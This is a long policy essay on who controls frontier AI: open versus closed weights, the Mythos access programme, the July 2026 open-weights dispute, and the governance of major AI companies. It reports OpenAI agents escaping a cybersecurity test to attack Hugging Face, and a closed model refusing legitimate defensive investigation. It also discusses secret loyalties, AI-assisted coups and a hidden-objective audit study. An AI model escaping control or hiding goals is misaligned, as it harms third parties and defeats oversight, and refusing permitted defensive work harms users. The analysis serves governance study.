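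Rival elites look like a sturdier check on a single controller. Princes sheltered Luther, and king and Parliament broke up English licensing of the press by fighting each other, because each had its own money, soldiers and printers. Replacing enforcers with AI would not remove such rivals if they had comparable AI, as several companies and two states now do. A rival that rents its AI from the controller is a much weaker check. During the June 2026 dispute, the US government decided which institutions could use Mythos, so a critic of the government who depended on that model would have needed the government's approval to use it. Rivalry would also stop being a check if one project pulled far ahead.

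English licensing also ended because the law had an expiry date and Parliament didn't renew it. An expiry date can work no matter who does the enforcing, as long as the people in charge still obey the law. But ending a rule achieves little if the government keeps the power to make another. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, and in May the Trump administration rescinded the rule before its main obligations took effect. The 2018 statute behind the rule stayed in force, and officials relied on the same authority for their order to Anthropic a year later. An expiry date also can't end a monopoly that rests on a company's better technology, because that monopoly doesn't depend on a statute.

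### Arguing from a few famous cases

Historians tend to study notorious monopolies, which makes monopoly look more harmful than it usually is. People remember the Stationers because Milton attacked them, and Montesinos because he filmed his own bribes. Books about censorship rarely mention the public broadcasters in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, which had national television largely to themselves until the late 1980s or later, while those countries remained among the freest in the world.

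The record can also understate harm, because it omits the books that frightened scholars never wrote and the slants that nobody noticed. It is hard to say which error is larger. Arguments against regulation have the same problem. A history of scares about novels and comic books makes lawmakers look foolish because most of those fears came to nothing, but leaded petrol, which Howard mentions for another purpose, stayed on sale for decades until legislators intervened.

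Even a fair sample would be too small to show how often monopolies last. Suppose a historian drew six information monopolies at random and found that all six had ended. If a share *p* of such monopolies lasts indefinitely, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)⁶, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 39%. Six endings out of six would therefore be compatible with more than a third of such monopolies lasting indefinitely. This calculation also assumes independent cases, and the real ones are not independent, since Venice was enforcing Rome's list. An ending is also little comfort if it comes late. English licensing lasted, with interruptions, for 138 years, and the Church kept its Index until 1966.

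Historical cases are better evidence of how something can happen than of how often it does. One well-documented example is enough to show that a government can get a private monopolist to do its policing, or that banning a few books can make printers wary of many others. There is good reason to expect both patterns with AI, because they depend on commercial interest and fear of punishment, which a new technology doesn't change. A precedent can also suggest ideas without being a close match. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that scholars use even the comparison with nuclear technology for several purposes that don't require the two to be alike.

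We can't estimate from these precedents how likely one body is to gain control of AI, or how likely it would then be to do harm. They are least useful for judging whether such control could become permanent, because every past monopolist needed people to carry out its orders. Even the Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition still employed many people who could have refused.

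## Is it safer for many to hold powerful AI, or for few?

Spreading powerful AI widely would make it harder for one controller to dominate everyone else, but it would also give capable systems to people who want to commit mass murder. Most writers on this take one of three positions. Some want wide release, so that anyone can run a capable model. Others want very few copies, closely guarded. A third group wants several strong holders who can stop one another, with narrow limits on the most dangerous uses.

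The number of holders has opposite effects on two kinds of harm. If someone uses AI to attempt a coup, others with comparable AI may be able to stop it, so extra holders can add safety. Nobody can call back a virus once it is spreading, so in that case every extra holder adds danger. Suppose one person in ten million would release a pandemic virus if AI made it easy, which is an invented figure. The chance that at least one of *n* users would do so is

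1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)ⁿ

With 200 users that is 0.002%, and with ten million users it is 63%.

### The case for wide release

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) for "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect everyone without putting anybody in charge. His examples include vaccines, air filters, software that its makers can mathematically prove correct, and systems that let users correct false posts. He argues that people can live in small self-governing communities when defence is easy, as the Swiss long did behind their mountains, but need a powerful protector, who may then rule them, when attack is easy.

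Buterin also reported that in each of nine Twitter polls, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly by a single group, whether a company, a government or an international body. His followers aren't a representative sample.

In 2025 he added an emergency brake. Large AI chips would need fresh approval every week from several international bodies, which could withhold it to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The bodies would have to approve every chip or none, so they could not favour one company. This is a substantial concession from a defender of decentralisation, since a few bodies would control the brake.

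Companies that build or use open-weight models made a more commercial case in an open letter of July 2026, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, that a closed model can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that if society relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. They accepted that a developer loses control of the weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

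An incident that month supported their point about defence. OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Hugging Face tried to investigate with a closed commercial model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. The company then switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The closed model's developer could loosen the safeguards for defenders it has verified, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for verification.

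### Publicly owned compute

The signatories also asked for more compute for start-ups and researchers, since weights are of little use without chips. Andy Konwinski co-founded the software company Databricks, which signed the letter. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, but objects to a few private companies deciding who can work at the frontier. He makes a more ambitious proposal than the letter's, for a shared research commons with enough resources to compete with those companies.

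Existing public facilities are far too small to train a rival to the leading AI models. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100. That is about 0.1% of the computing power Google owned at the end of that year. Academics can use Isambard-AI to study and adapt open models. A much larger public data centre would also need protection from the government that paid for it, or ministers could decide which researchers got chips. Its managers could perhaps work at arm's length from the government, as the BBC's do.

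### What open weights leave unequal

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the number of copies they can run depends on how many chips they have. Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs about 18 H100 chips just to hold its weights. A university with 18 H100s can run one copy, while Google, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, has room for roughly 280,000.

The best model is also rarely open. Open models trail released closed models by four to seven months, and a developer may use a model privately for months before releasing it. If a company kept a model in-house for three months and open models took another six to match it, the public would be nine months behind. The company could use the model during that time to build the next one. It could also study every open model for useful techniques, while outsiders could not study the weights of its closed model.

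Many of these advantages matter mainly for work that takes many copies of a model, such as running a ministry, monitoring a population or automating AI research. One copy may be enough for a patient checking a diagnosis or a terrorist planning an attack. Open weights therefore offer limited protection against a large controller while exposing the public to much of the risk from a lone attacker.

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, includes a hypothetical scenario in which wide release backfires. A company releases an open-weight model with safeguards against malicious retraining, and researchers break them within months. Criminals then use modified copies to attack shops and city governments. Small firms have to buy protection from the closed-model companies, so the release strengthens the businesses it might have kept in check.

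### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for keeping powerful technology in few hands in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make from glass, metal and a battery, without enriched uranium. A few people out of billions would probably have used them, and cities might not have survived. Physicists did not know that building a bomb would be hard until they had studied how to do it, so humanity was lucky and cannot count on the same luck with every later invention.

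His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things almost everyone opposes.
- No global authority can reliably solve problems that need all states to cooperate.
- People have many different motives, and some would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

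He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world GDP falling by more than half for over a decade.

Bostrom mainly proposes extremely effective preventive policing if the danger comes from individuals. In his extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings for signs of a forbidden weapon. If the danger comes from states, he proposes effective global governance. Together these could amount to what he had earlier called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system.

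Bostrom does not claim to know that such a technology exists, and he acknowledges that the surveillance could make tyranny worse. But if an AI model could guide an unskilled person through making a pandemic virus, every unguarded copy would be something like his easy bomb. Governments could try to control the ingredients instead, for example by having DNA suppliers check orders. That would allow much wider access to AI, but only while every dangerous weapon needed an ingredient that somebody could control.

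### A single project and the nuclear comparison

Some proposals would put all development of the most advanced AI in one organisation. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium that would be the only body allowed to build it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a national version modelled on the Manhattan Project.

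A single project would have no competitor to beat, so it could delay a model that failed a safety test. Guards would have fewer sites to protect from spies, and legislators would have one organization to question. With several independent developers, every one of them would have to hold back a dangerous model to prevent its release. If five developers each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would release it would be 41%.

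A national project would remove competition only inside its own country. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought tentatively concluded in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024) that such a project would do more harm than good. They found its effects on security and the race with China hard to predict, but thought it would clearly make it easier for a few people to seize power. As a compromise, the project could license its models to many companies to adapt and sell. That would widen access, but its leaders could still cut off any company they disliked.

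The first attempt to put nuclear technology under one international body failed. In 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a US plan for an authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to penalties that it could not veto, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. A country that is behind has little reason to trust the leader's promise to share later, and the same distrust would affect an international AI project.

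Governments had more success in limiting the number of nuclear states. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped, as did American promises to defend allies. It also helped that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to produce and which inspectors can measure. Model weights are harder to inspect because anyone with access to them can copy them onto a drive. Inspectors would find it easier to track the chips, which come from very few factories and use a great deal of power in large numbers.

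Supporters of a balance of power can also point to nuclear weapons. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, when only one country had them, and fear of retaliation is a plausible reason. Deterrence works on a government with territory to lose, but it would not work on a lone attacker who was willing to die or whom investigators could not identify.

### Several strong holders

Dean Ball argues for balance in an essay of 20 August 2026 that launched a new OpenAI blog. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies and would lead OpenAI's Strategic Futures team. The essay carries a note that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

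Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, shares Forethought's worry that machines could let rulers govern without people's cooperation. He finds a remedy in the approach of the American founders, who set several strong institutions against one another rather than trying to break power into the smallest possible pieces. They often described this arrangement in terms of Newton's physics, as bodies holding one another in orbit.

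For AI, Ball rejects both a world where any malicious person can easily harm millions and a world where one or a few companies control the economy. He wants individuals to have broad access to AI, even if that means somewhat less security and growth, with collective limits only on a small category of serious risks. He thinks investigators should be able to trace an AI system's action to a responsible person or organisation if the action could injure bystanders or damage their property. In many other settings, he thinks people should be free to use AI anonymously.

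Ball admits that these principles are in tension. A developer cannot easily know which anonymous conversation will lead to a dangerous act. Ball doesn't say how many strong holders a balance requires, or who would restore it if one of them pulled ahead.

Forethought's report on coups recommends, more specifically, that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has them alone. For example, a legislature might be guaranteed AI as good as the president's and use it to review his orders. Developers could do this without publishing the weights, so it would not give every criminal the same capabilities. But if the legislature relied on the president's supplier, and that supplier had built a secret loyalty into the model, the legislature would be a poor check on him. The legislature would need a second supplier, or staff who could inspect the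 first one's model.

Whether several holders are safer than one depends heavily on how well they can stop one another, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance per year of trying to seize power, and that a sole holder always succeeds. With five holders, the chance of at least one attempt rises to 4.9%. Five are then safer than one only if the others defeat about four attempts in five. Rivals might manage that if they were close in strength, but not if they colluded or the leader was far ahead. Competition also adds a danger, because it gives each holder a reason to cut safety work to keep up.

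### Who got Claude Mythos?

Anthropic kept tight control of Claude Mythos Preview when it released the model in April 2026. It believed the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. It therefore withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

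Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* cites a Financial Times report that the new partners included Samsung, NATO and the New York Stock Exchange. A few Indian organisations also got access, but Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* does not name them.

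Anthropic chose the partners. It said that a successful attack on any of their code would be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic reported that the first group found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month. Many people outside the programme use the same software, so they benefit when the partners repair it.

They benefit less if they run specialised software that no partner maintains, or if they install updates slowly. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told SC Media that "the rest of us are still outside the club". Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so, which was also a reason for suspicion. Those companies run or supply much of the world's computing, so an impartial committee would probably have picked them too. But no such committee existed, and outsiders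 could not tell whether the companies were chosen for good reasons or as a favour.

Confidentiality made this worse at first because the partners' agreements limited what they could disclose. Anthropic later let them share their findings with other companies, governments and the press. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* adds that some people suspected the caution was partly marketing. In Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that if attackers use the best models, defenders have to pay for them too, which would give makers such as Anthropic large and lasting profits.

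OpenAI followed with a similar programme, Daybreak, in May. In September it said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access through Daybreak. As with Mythos, the company that built and sells the model also decides who can use its full capabilities.

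### The dispute over open weights in July 2026

The dispute began when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Reports followed that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) says the Trump administration was also weighing sanctions on the developers of these models over alleged theft of American technology.

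Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published the open letter against such restrictions on 24 July. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported 25 signatories, none of them OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI and Google signed within days, and by 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, but Anthropic had not.

| Organisation | Position on the letter | Commercial interest |
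|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led it | Wider use of AI sells more chips |
| Microsoft | Signed at the start | Sells cloud computing to customers who run their own models |
| Palantir | Signed at the start | Builds custom open-weight models for US agencies with Nvidia |
| Google | Signed within days | Sells closed models, but also rents out computing power |
| OpenAI | Signed within days | Sells closed models that cheap open ones undercut |
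| Anthropic | Did not sign | Sells only closed models |

Shepard (2026) points out Nvidia's interest in chip sales. Self-interest explains OpenAI's signature less easily, since a ban would have removed some of its cheapest competitors. Lichtenberg (2026) notes that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had earlier warned Washington about strong Chinese open models. But OpenAI gave up little by signing, and it avoided the criticism that Anthropic received. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic would not stop until it had crippled open source, according to *KI-Hammer bei Anthropic* (2026).

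In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that a ban that applied to American businesses would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop terrorists or hostile states. He most feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, perhaps in secret, and he said this danger would be the same whether or not anyone published its weights.

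He proposed instead that the United States keep advanced chips from China and stop large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. He also proposed that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, have to pass safety tests before release. AI Central's *Cui Bono* observes that these proposals suit Anthropic commercially. Chip controls and limits on distillation would protect the money it has spent on training. The testing proposal is harder to dismiss as self-interested, because it would also apply to Anthropic's models. Still, an open model might fail a test that a closed one passed, since users can remove an open model's safeguards.

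Amodei and the letter's signatories agreed on more than their argument suggested. Both opposed a general ban and wanted narrow measures against the theft of closed models. They disagreed about who gains more when everyone has a capable model. Amodei thought attackers were at least as likely to benefit as defenders, and wanted to settle the question with tests. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found his cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

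### Altman's warnings

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in August that he worried about a handful of companies or people controlling AI. He thought fear of losing control to AI could lead to this, because frightened people might "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took this as a veiled reference to Amodei, though Altman did not name him.

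In September Altman posted a more balanced version. Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, describes his "narrow middle path" between people losing control to AI and one person, company or country gaining too much power through it. Altman backed independent auditors and common federal safety rules, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Shares 2 Ways AI Progress Could Go*. In another interview he said the world was better off with several competing AI efforts (TechRadar, *'We can't get it back'*).

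Altman runs one of the few companies that could become the single controller he warns about, so his warning goes partly against his interest, but his remedy does not. If several developers competed under shared safety rules, OpenAI would remain one of them. New companies would find it harder to join because the safety work, as he accepts, is slow and expensive. This arrangement would also restrain Anthropic, whose models were slightly ahead of OpenAI's on some rankings that September.

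### Can defence keep pace with attack?

For software, the answer may change as AI improves. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when both sides get better tools, attackers can gain at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance *x* of finding any one of them. If defenders repair everything they find, the chance that attackers find at least one flaw the defenders missed is

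1 − (1 − *x*(1 − *x*))¹⁰

When both sides' tools are poor and *x* is 1%, that chance is about 9%. It rises to 94% when *x* is 50%, then falls back to 9% when *x* is 99%, because few flaws are left to find. A head start for defenders helps most at middle values of *x*, where the risk is highest. If defenders find 90% of the flaws and attackers find 50%, the chance falls from 94% to 40%. This reduction is the best argument for programmes like Glasswing, though real defenders don't repair everything. An update can also show attackers where a flaw was, which endangers anyone slow to install it.

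Defenders are much less likely to keep up with attackers in biology than in cybersecurity. A company can send a software update to millions of machines overnight. Covid-19 vaccines arrived unusually fast, but American regulators authorised the first one eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and vaccinating the world took far longer. Amodei uses the American vaccine programme to argue that defence against an engineered virus would take years even in the best case. Better air filters and stockpiled masks could shorten that, as Buterin hopes, but only if governments put them in place beforehand. So a model whose cyber abilities are safe enough to release could still be too dangerous to release because of its biological ones.

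### How long will open models lag?

The lag determines how much time defenders have. Anthropic expected other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months. That might be enough time to repair the most important software, but not to prepare for an engineered pandemic. Supporters of tight control therefore want a longer lag, and Amodei's limits on chips and distillation would probably lengthen it. Those who favor wide release want it shorter, because an open model that is years out of date can't serve as a check on a leading developer.

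Even a longer lag would not keep a given capability out of reach permanently. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued and the price of compute stayed the same, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1.6 million four years later. Authorities would then have to monitor thousands of small data centres instead of a few large ones. Keeping powerful AI in few hands would require more intrusive policing every year, unless the authorities used the time to build defences that made the older models harmless.

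### Can a single holder be held to account?

Anthropic's Mythos model is only a partial test of whether it is safer for many or for few to hold powerful AI, because Anthropic had competitors and was subject to a government. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) recounts how the US export order of June kept the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. A state can therefore overrule a company, but a single national project would answer to the same state that ran it.

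Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent. The United States has courts, elections and a free press, yet the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval. The country has lived with that partly because a bomb is useless for most of what a ruler might want. AI could help a ruler read people's letters, run a tax office or win an election, which a bomb can't do.

Supporters of keeping powerful AI in few hands can reply that several people could share control of one system. A legislature might have to approve its uses, and separate institutions might each hold a key needed to run it. This could keep dangerous copies rare without giving one person sole command. It would work as long as the key-holders remained independent, but if one faction gained control of them all, no rival system would exist to stop it.

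## What can bind the companies that build frontier AI?

Meta and xAI each have one man with enough votes to defeat any attempt to remove him. OpenAI and Anthropic have given other bodies some power over their boards, and governments have begun to regulate all the leading developers. But most of the new rules cover accidents and misuse by customers, and barely cover a chief executive's misuse of the company's own models.

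In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and can dismiss the chief executive. Whoever chooses the directors therefore has the final say, at least formally.

### OpenAI's board crisis of 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back and replace most of the directors who had removed him. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety.

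The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out, because employees threatened to resign and OpenAI was worth little without them. Many employees also had a financial reason to want stability, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. A workforce of AI systems wouldn't threaten to resign, so a future board might find it easier to remove a chief executive, provided the systems took orders from the board and not from the chief executive.

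Fortune (2026) describes a paper that argues that guardians like OpenAI's old board defeat their own purpose. The board put investors' money at risk, Altman stayed, and the directors and many of the researchers who cared most about safety left. One failure is weak evidence against all such guardians, especially since these directors had given the staff almost no explanation.

### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

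In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation but gets its power from a special class of stock. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, obtained similar commitments, described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

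Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and keep control. It could also keep the stake and give up control, because the memorandum lets its board surrender the special stock. The Foundation would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, but the memorandum doesn't give him a veto.

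The committee has used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally asked for two delays and that its requests for information had held up other models. He said nobody had resisted. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) finds this encouraging but is more troubled by the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber tests.

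Outsiders don't know whether the committee heard about any of this in time. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff to oversee the company. The group also complained that everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board that September and became the second director without a seat on the corporation's board, though he attends its meetings without a vote.

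Neither the memorandum nor the corporation's charter defines "safety and security". If Altman reserved a new model for his own office, he might call it ordinary management even if the committee considered it a security matter. In June, OpenAI filed to sell shares to the public. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that Altman used the occasion to argue against control of AI by a few companies or governments. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep its powers after the sale.

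### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who choose some of the company's directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the trust could act only through the board.

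The seven founders hold a special share of their own, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, and the majority decides, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four founders who agree can therefore outvote all the public investors.

Descriptions of the seven-member board differ slightly. Stokel-Walker writes that the trust can appoint and remove four directors. According to an Associated Press report carried in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects three directors and the shareholders, led by the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee of the board must consent to that director's appointment or removal, and the Associated Press expects the founders to control the committee. Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, sits on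 it, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports.

If the trust lost confidence in Amodei, as OpenAI's directors did in Altman, its three directors would need a fourth vote to remove him, either from the seventh director or from one of the founders' three. If the seventh director sided with Amodei, the trust couldn't replace that director without the committee's consent. Amodei's position would be weaker if his fellow founders turned against him, because four of them could elect new directors who might vote with the trust's. He doesn't have the personal control that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have.

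A staff revolt might defeat the trust's directors even if they won the vote. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said shortly after OpenAI's crisis that she could imagine the same thing happening at Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trust has not yet come into open conflict with the founders. It is also unclear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave that decision to the board.

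When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, the design included a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's reason was that the design was an experiment and might need correcting. But the trust is meant to restrain shareholders, so the size of that supermajority matters a great deal.

### Founders who can't lose a vote

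Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, so Alphabet's chief executive can overrule or replace its head, Demis Hassabis. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half the shareholder votes, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they didn't think one company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks and kept full control.

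Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Meta's directors could dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Other shareholders can do little except complain. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta resisted activists who tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety.

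xAI has belonged to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that holders of its ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board, and that Musk controls most of those shares. He had 85.1% of all the votes before the company went public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Only the same ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, so in effect he would have to vote himself out. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called this "not common" in Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive.

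xAI also began with a public purpose in its charter. CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had given up its status as a benefit corporation the year before, without announcing it. A public purpose offers little protection if the person it is supposed to restrain can delete it.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Could they remove the chief executive against his will? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation | Yes, but staff and investors reversed it in 2023 |
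| Anthropic | The trust chooses three and shareholders three, and the seventh needs both sides | Yes, with four votes out of seven |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with Page and Brin holding just over half the votes | Yes, Alphabet can replace DeepMind's head |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding about 60% of the votes | Only until he replaced them |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, with Musk electing a majority | No |

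### Guarding against people inside the company

The power to dismiss a chief executive does not stop misuse that nobody notices. Developers often keep versions of their models that comply with requests the public version refuses, because they need them for safety testing. Someone with sole access to such a version, and enough compute, could use it to plan a takeover or to build a secret loyalty into the next model. Forethought recommends that security measures hold even against senior executives, and that AI systems doing research refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties or get around security.

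One safeguard would be a two-person rule. An executive who wanted to use an unrestricted model would need approval from someone who did not report to him. The software would record the session in a log that neither of them could alter, and an independent reviewer would read it. The weak point is the system's administrator, whom a chief executive might order to make an exception. If an AI system did the administrator's job, its training would have to cover such orders.

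Anthropic has adopted something close to this to prevent the theft of weights. In 2025 it said that access to its weights required approval from two people, but it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to withstand. In a February 2026 roadmap, it set a goal of keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Customers and journalists cannot check whether these controls bind the founders.

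### What a model specification can prove

OpenAI has published a model specification since 2024. Since January 2026, Anthropic's equivalent, Claude's constitution, has directed the model not to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. Google publishes short guidelines for its Gemini app, and xAI publishes Grok's prompts, but neither gives comparable detail about whose instructions take priority.

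Outsiders can ask the public version of Claude to help with a coup and see whether it refuses. They can't run the same test on a version that only employees use, and Anthropic's constitution applies only to its mainstream, generally available models. A specification therefore gives customers a good deal of protection but gives much less to a society worried about the company's own executives.

An audit could go further if the auditors had enough access. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. A real secret loyalty would probably be harder to find, because this objective was artificial and the teams knew something was hidden. The result is still a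 good reason to doubt any audit that relies only on talking to the model.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the first to learn that an executive is misusing a model. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After a public outcry, it dropped the terms and released former employees from them. That October it published a policy on raising concerns. Outsiders can read what the policy entitles staff to do, but they can't tell from it how managers treat staff who raise concerns.

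California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. It also requires the largest companies to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed strange training data would have to rely on general employment law. That law mostly protects reports of illegal acts, and secretly making a model loyal to its owner may not be illegal. European protection is broader in that the EU's whistleblower rules have covered reports of any breach of its AI Act since August 2026.

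### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have the most duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

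The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident counts only if the AI helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. An executive who used AI to win elections and then dismantle the courts might never cause such an incident. Frameworks must address insiders who transfer or modify unreleased weights without authorization, but a chief executive can usually authorize those actions.

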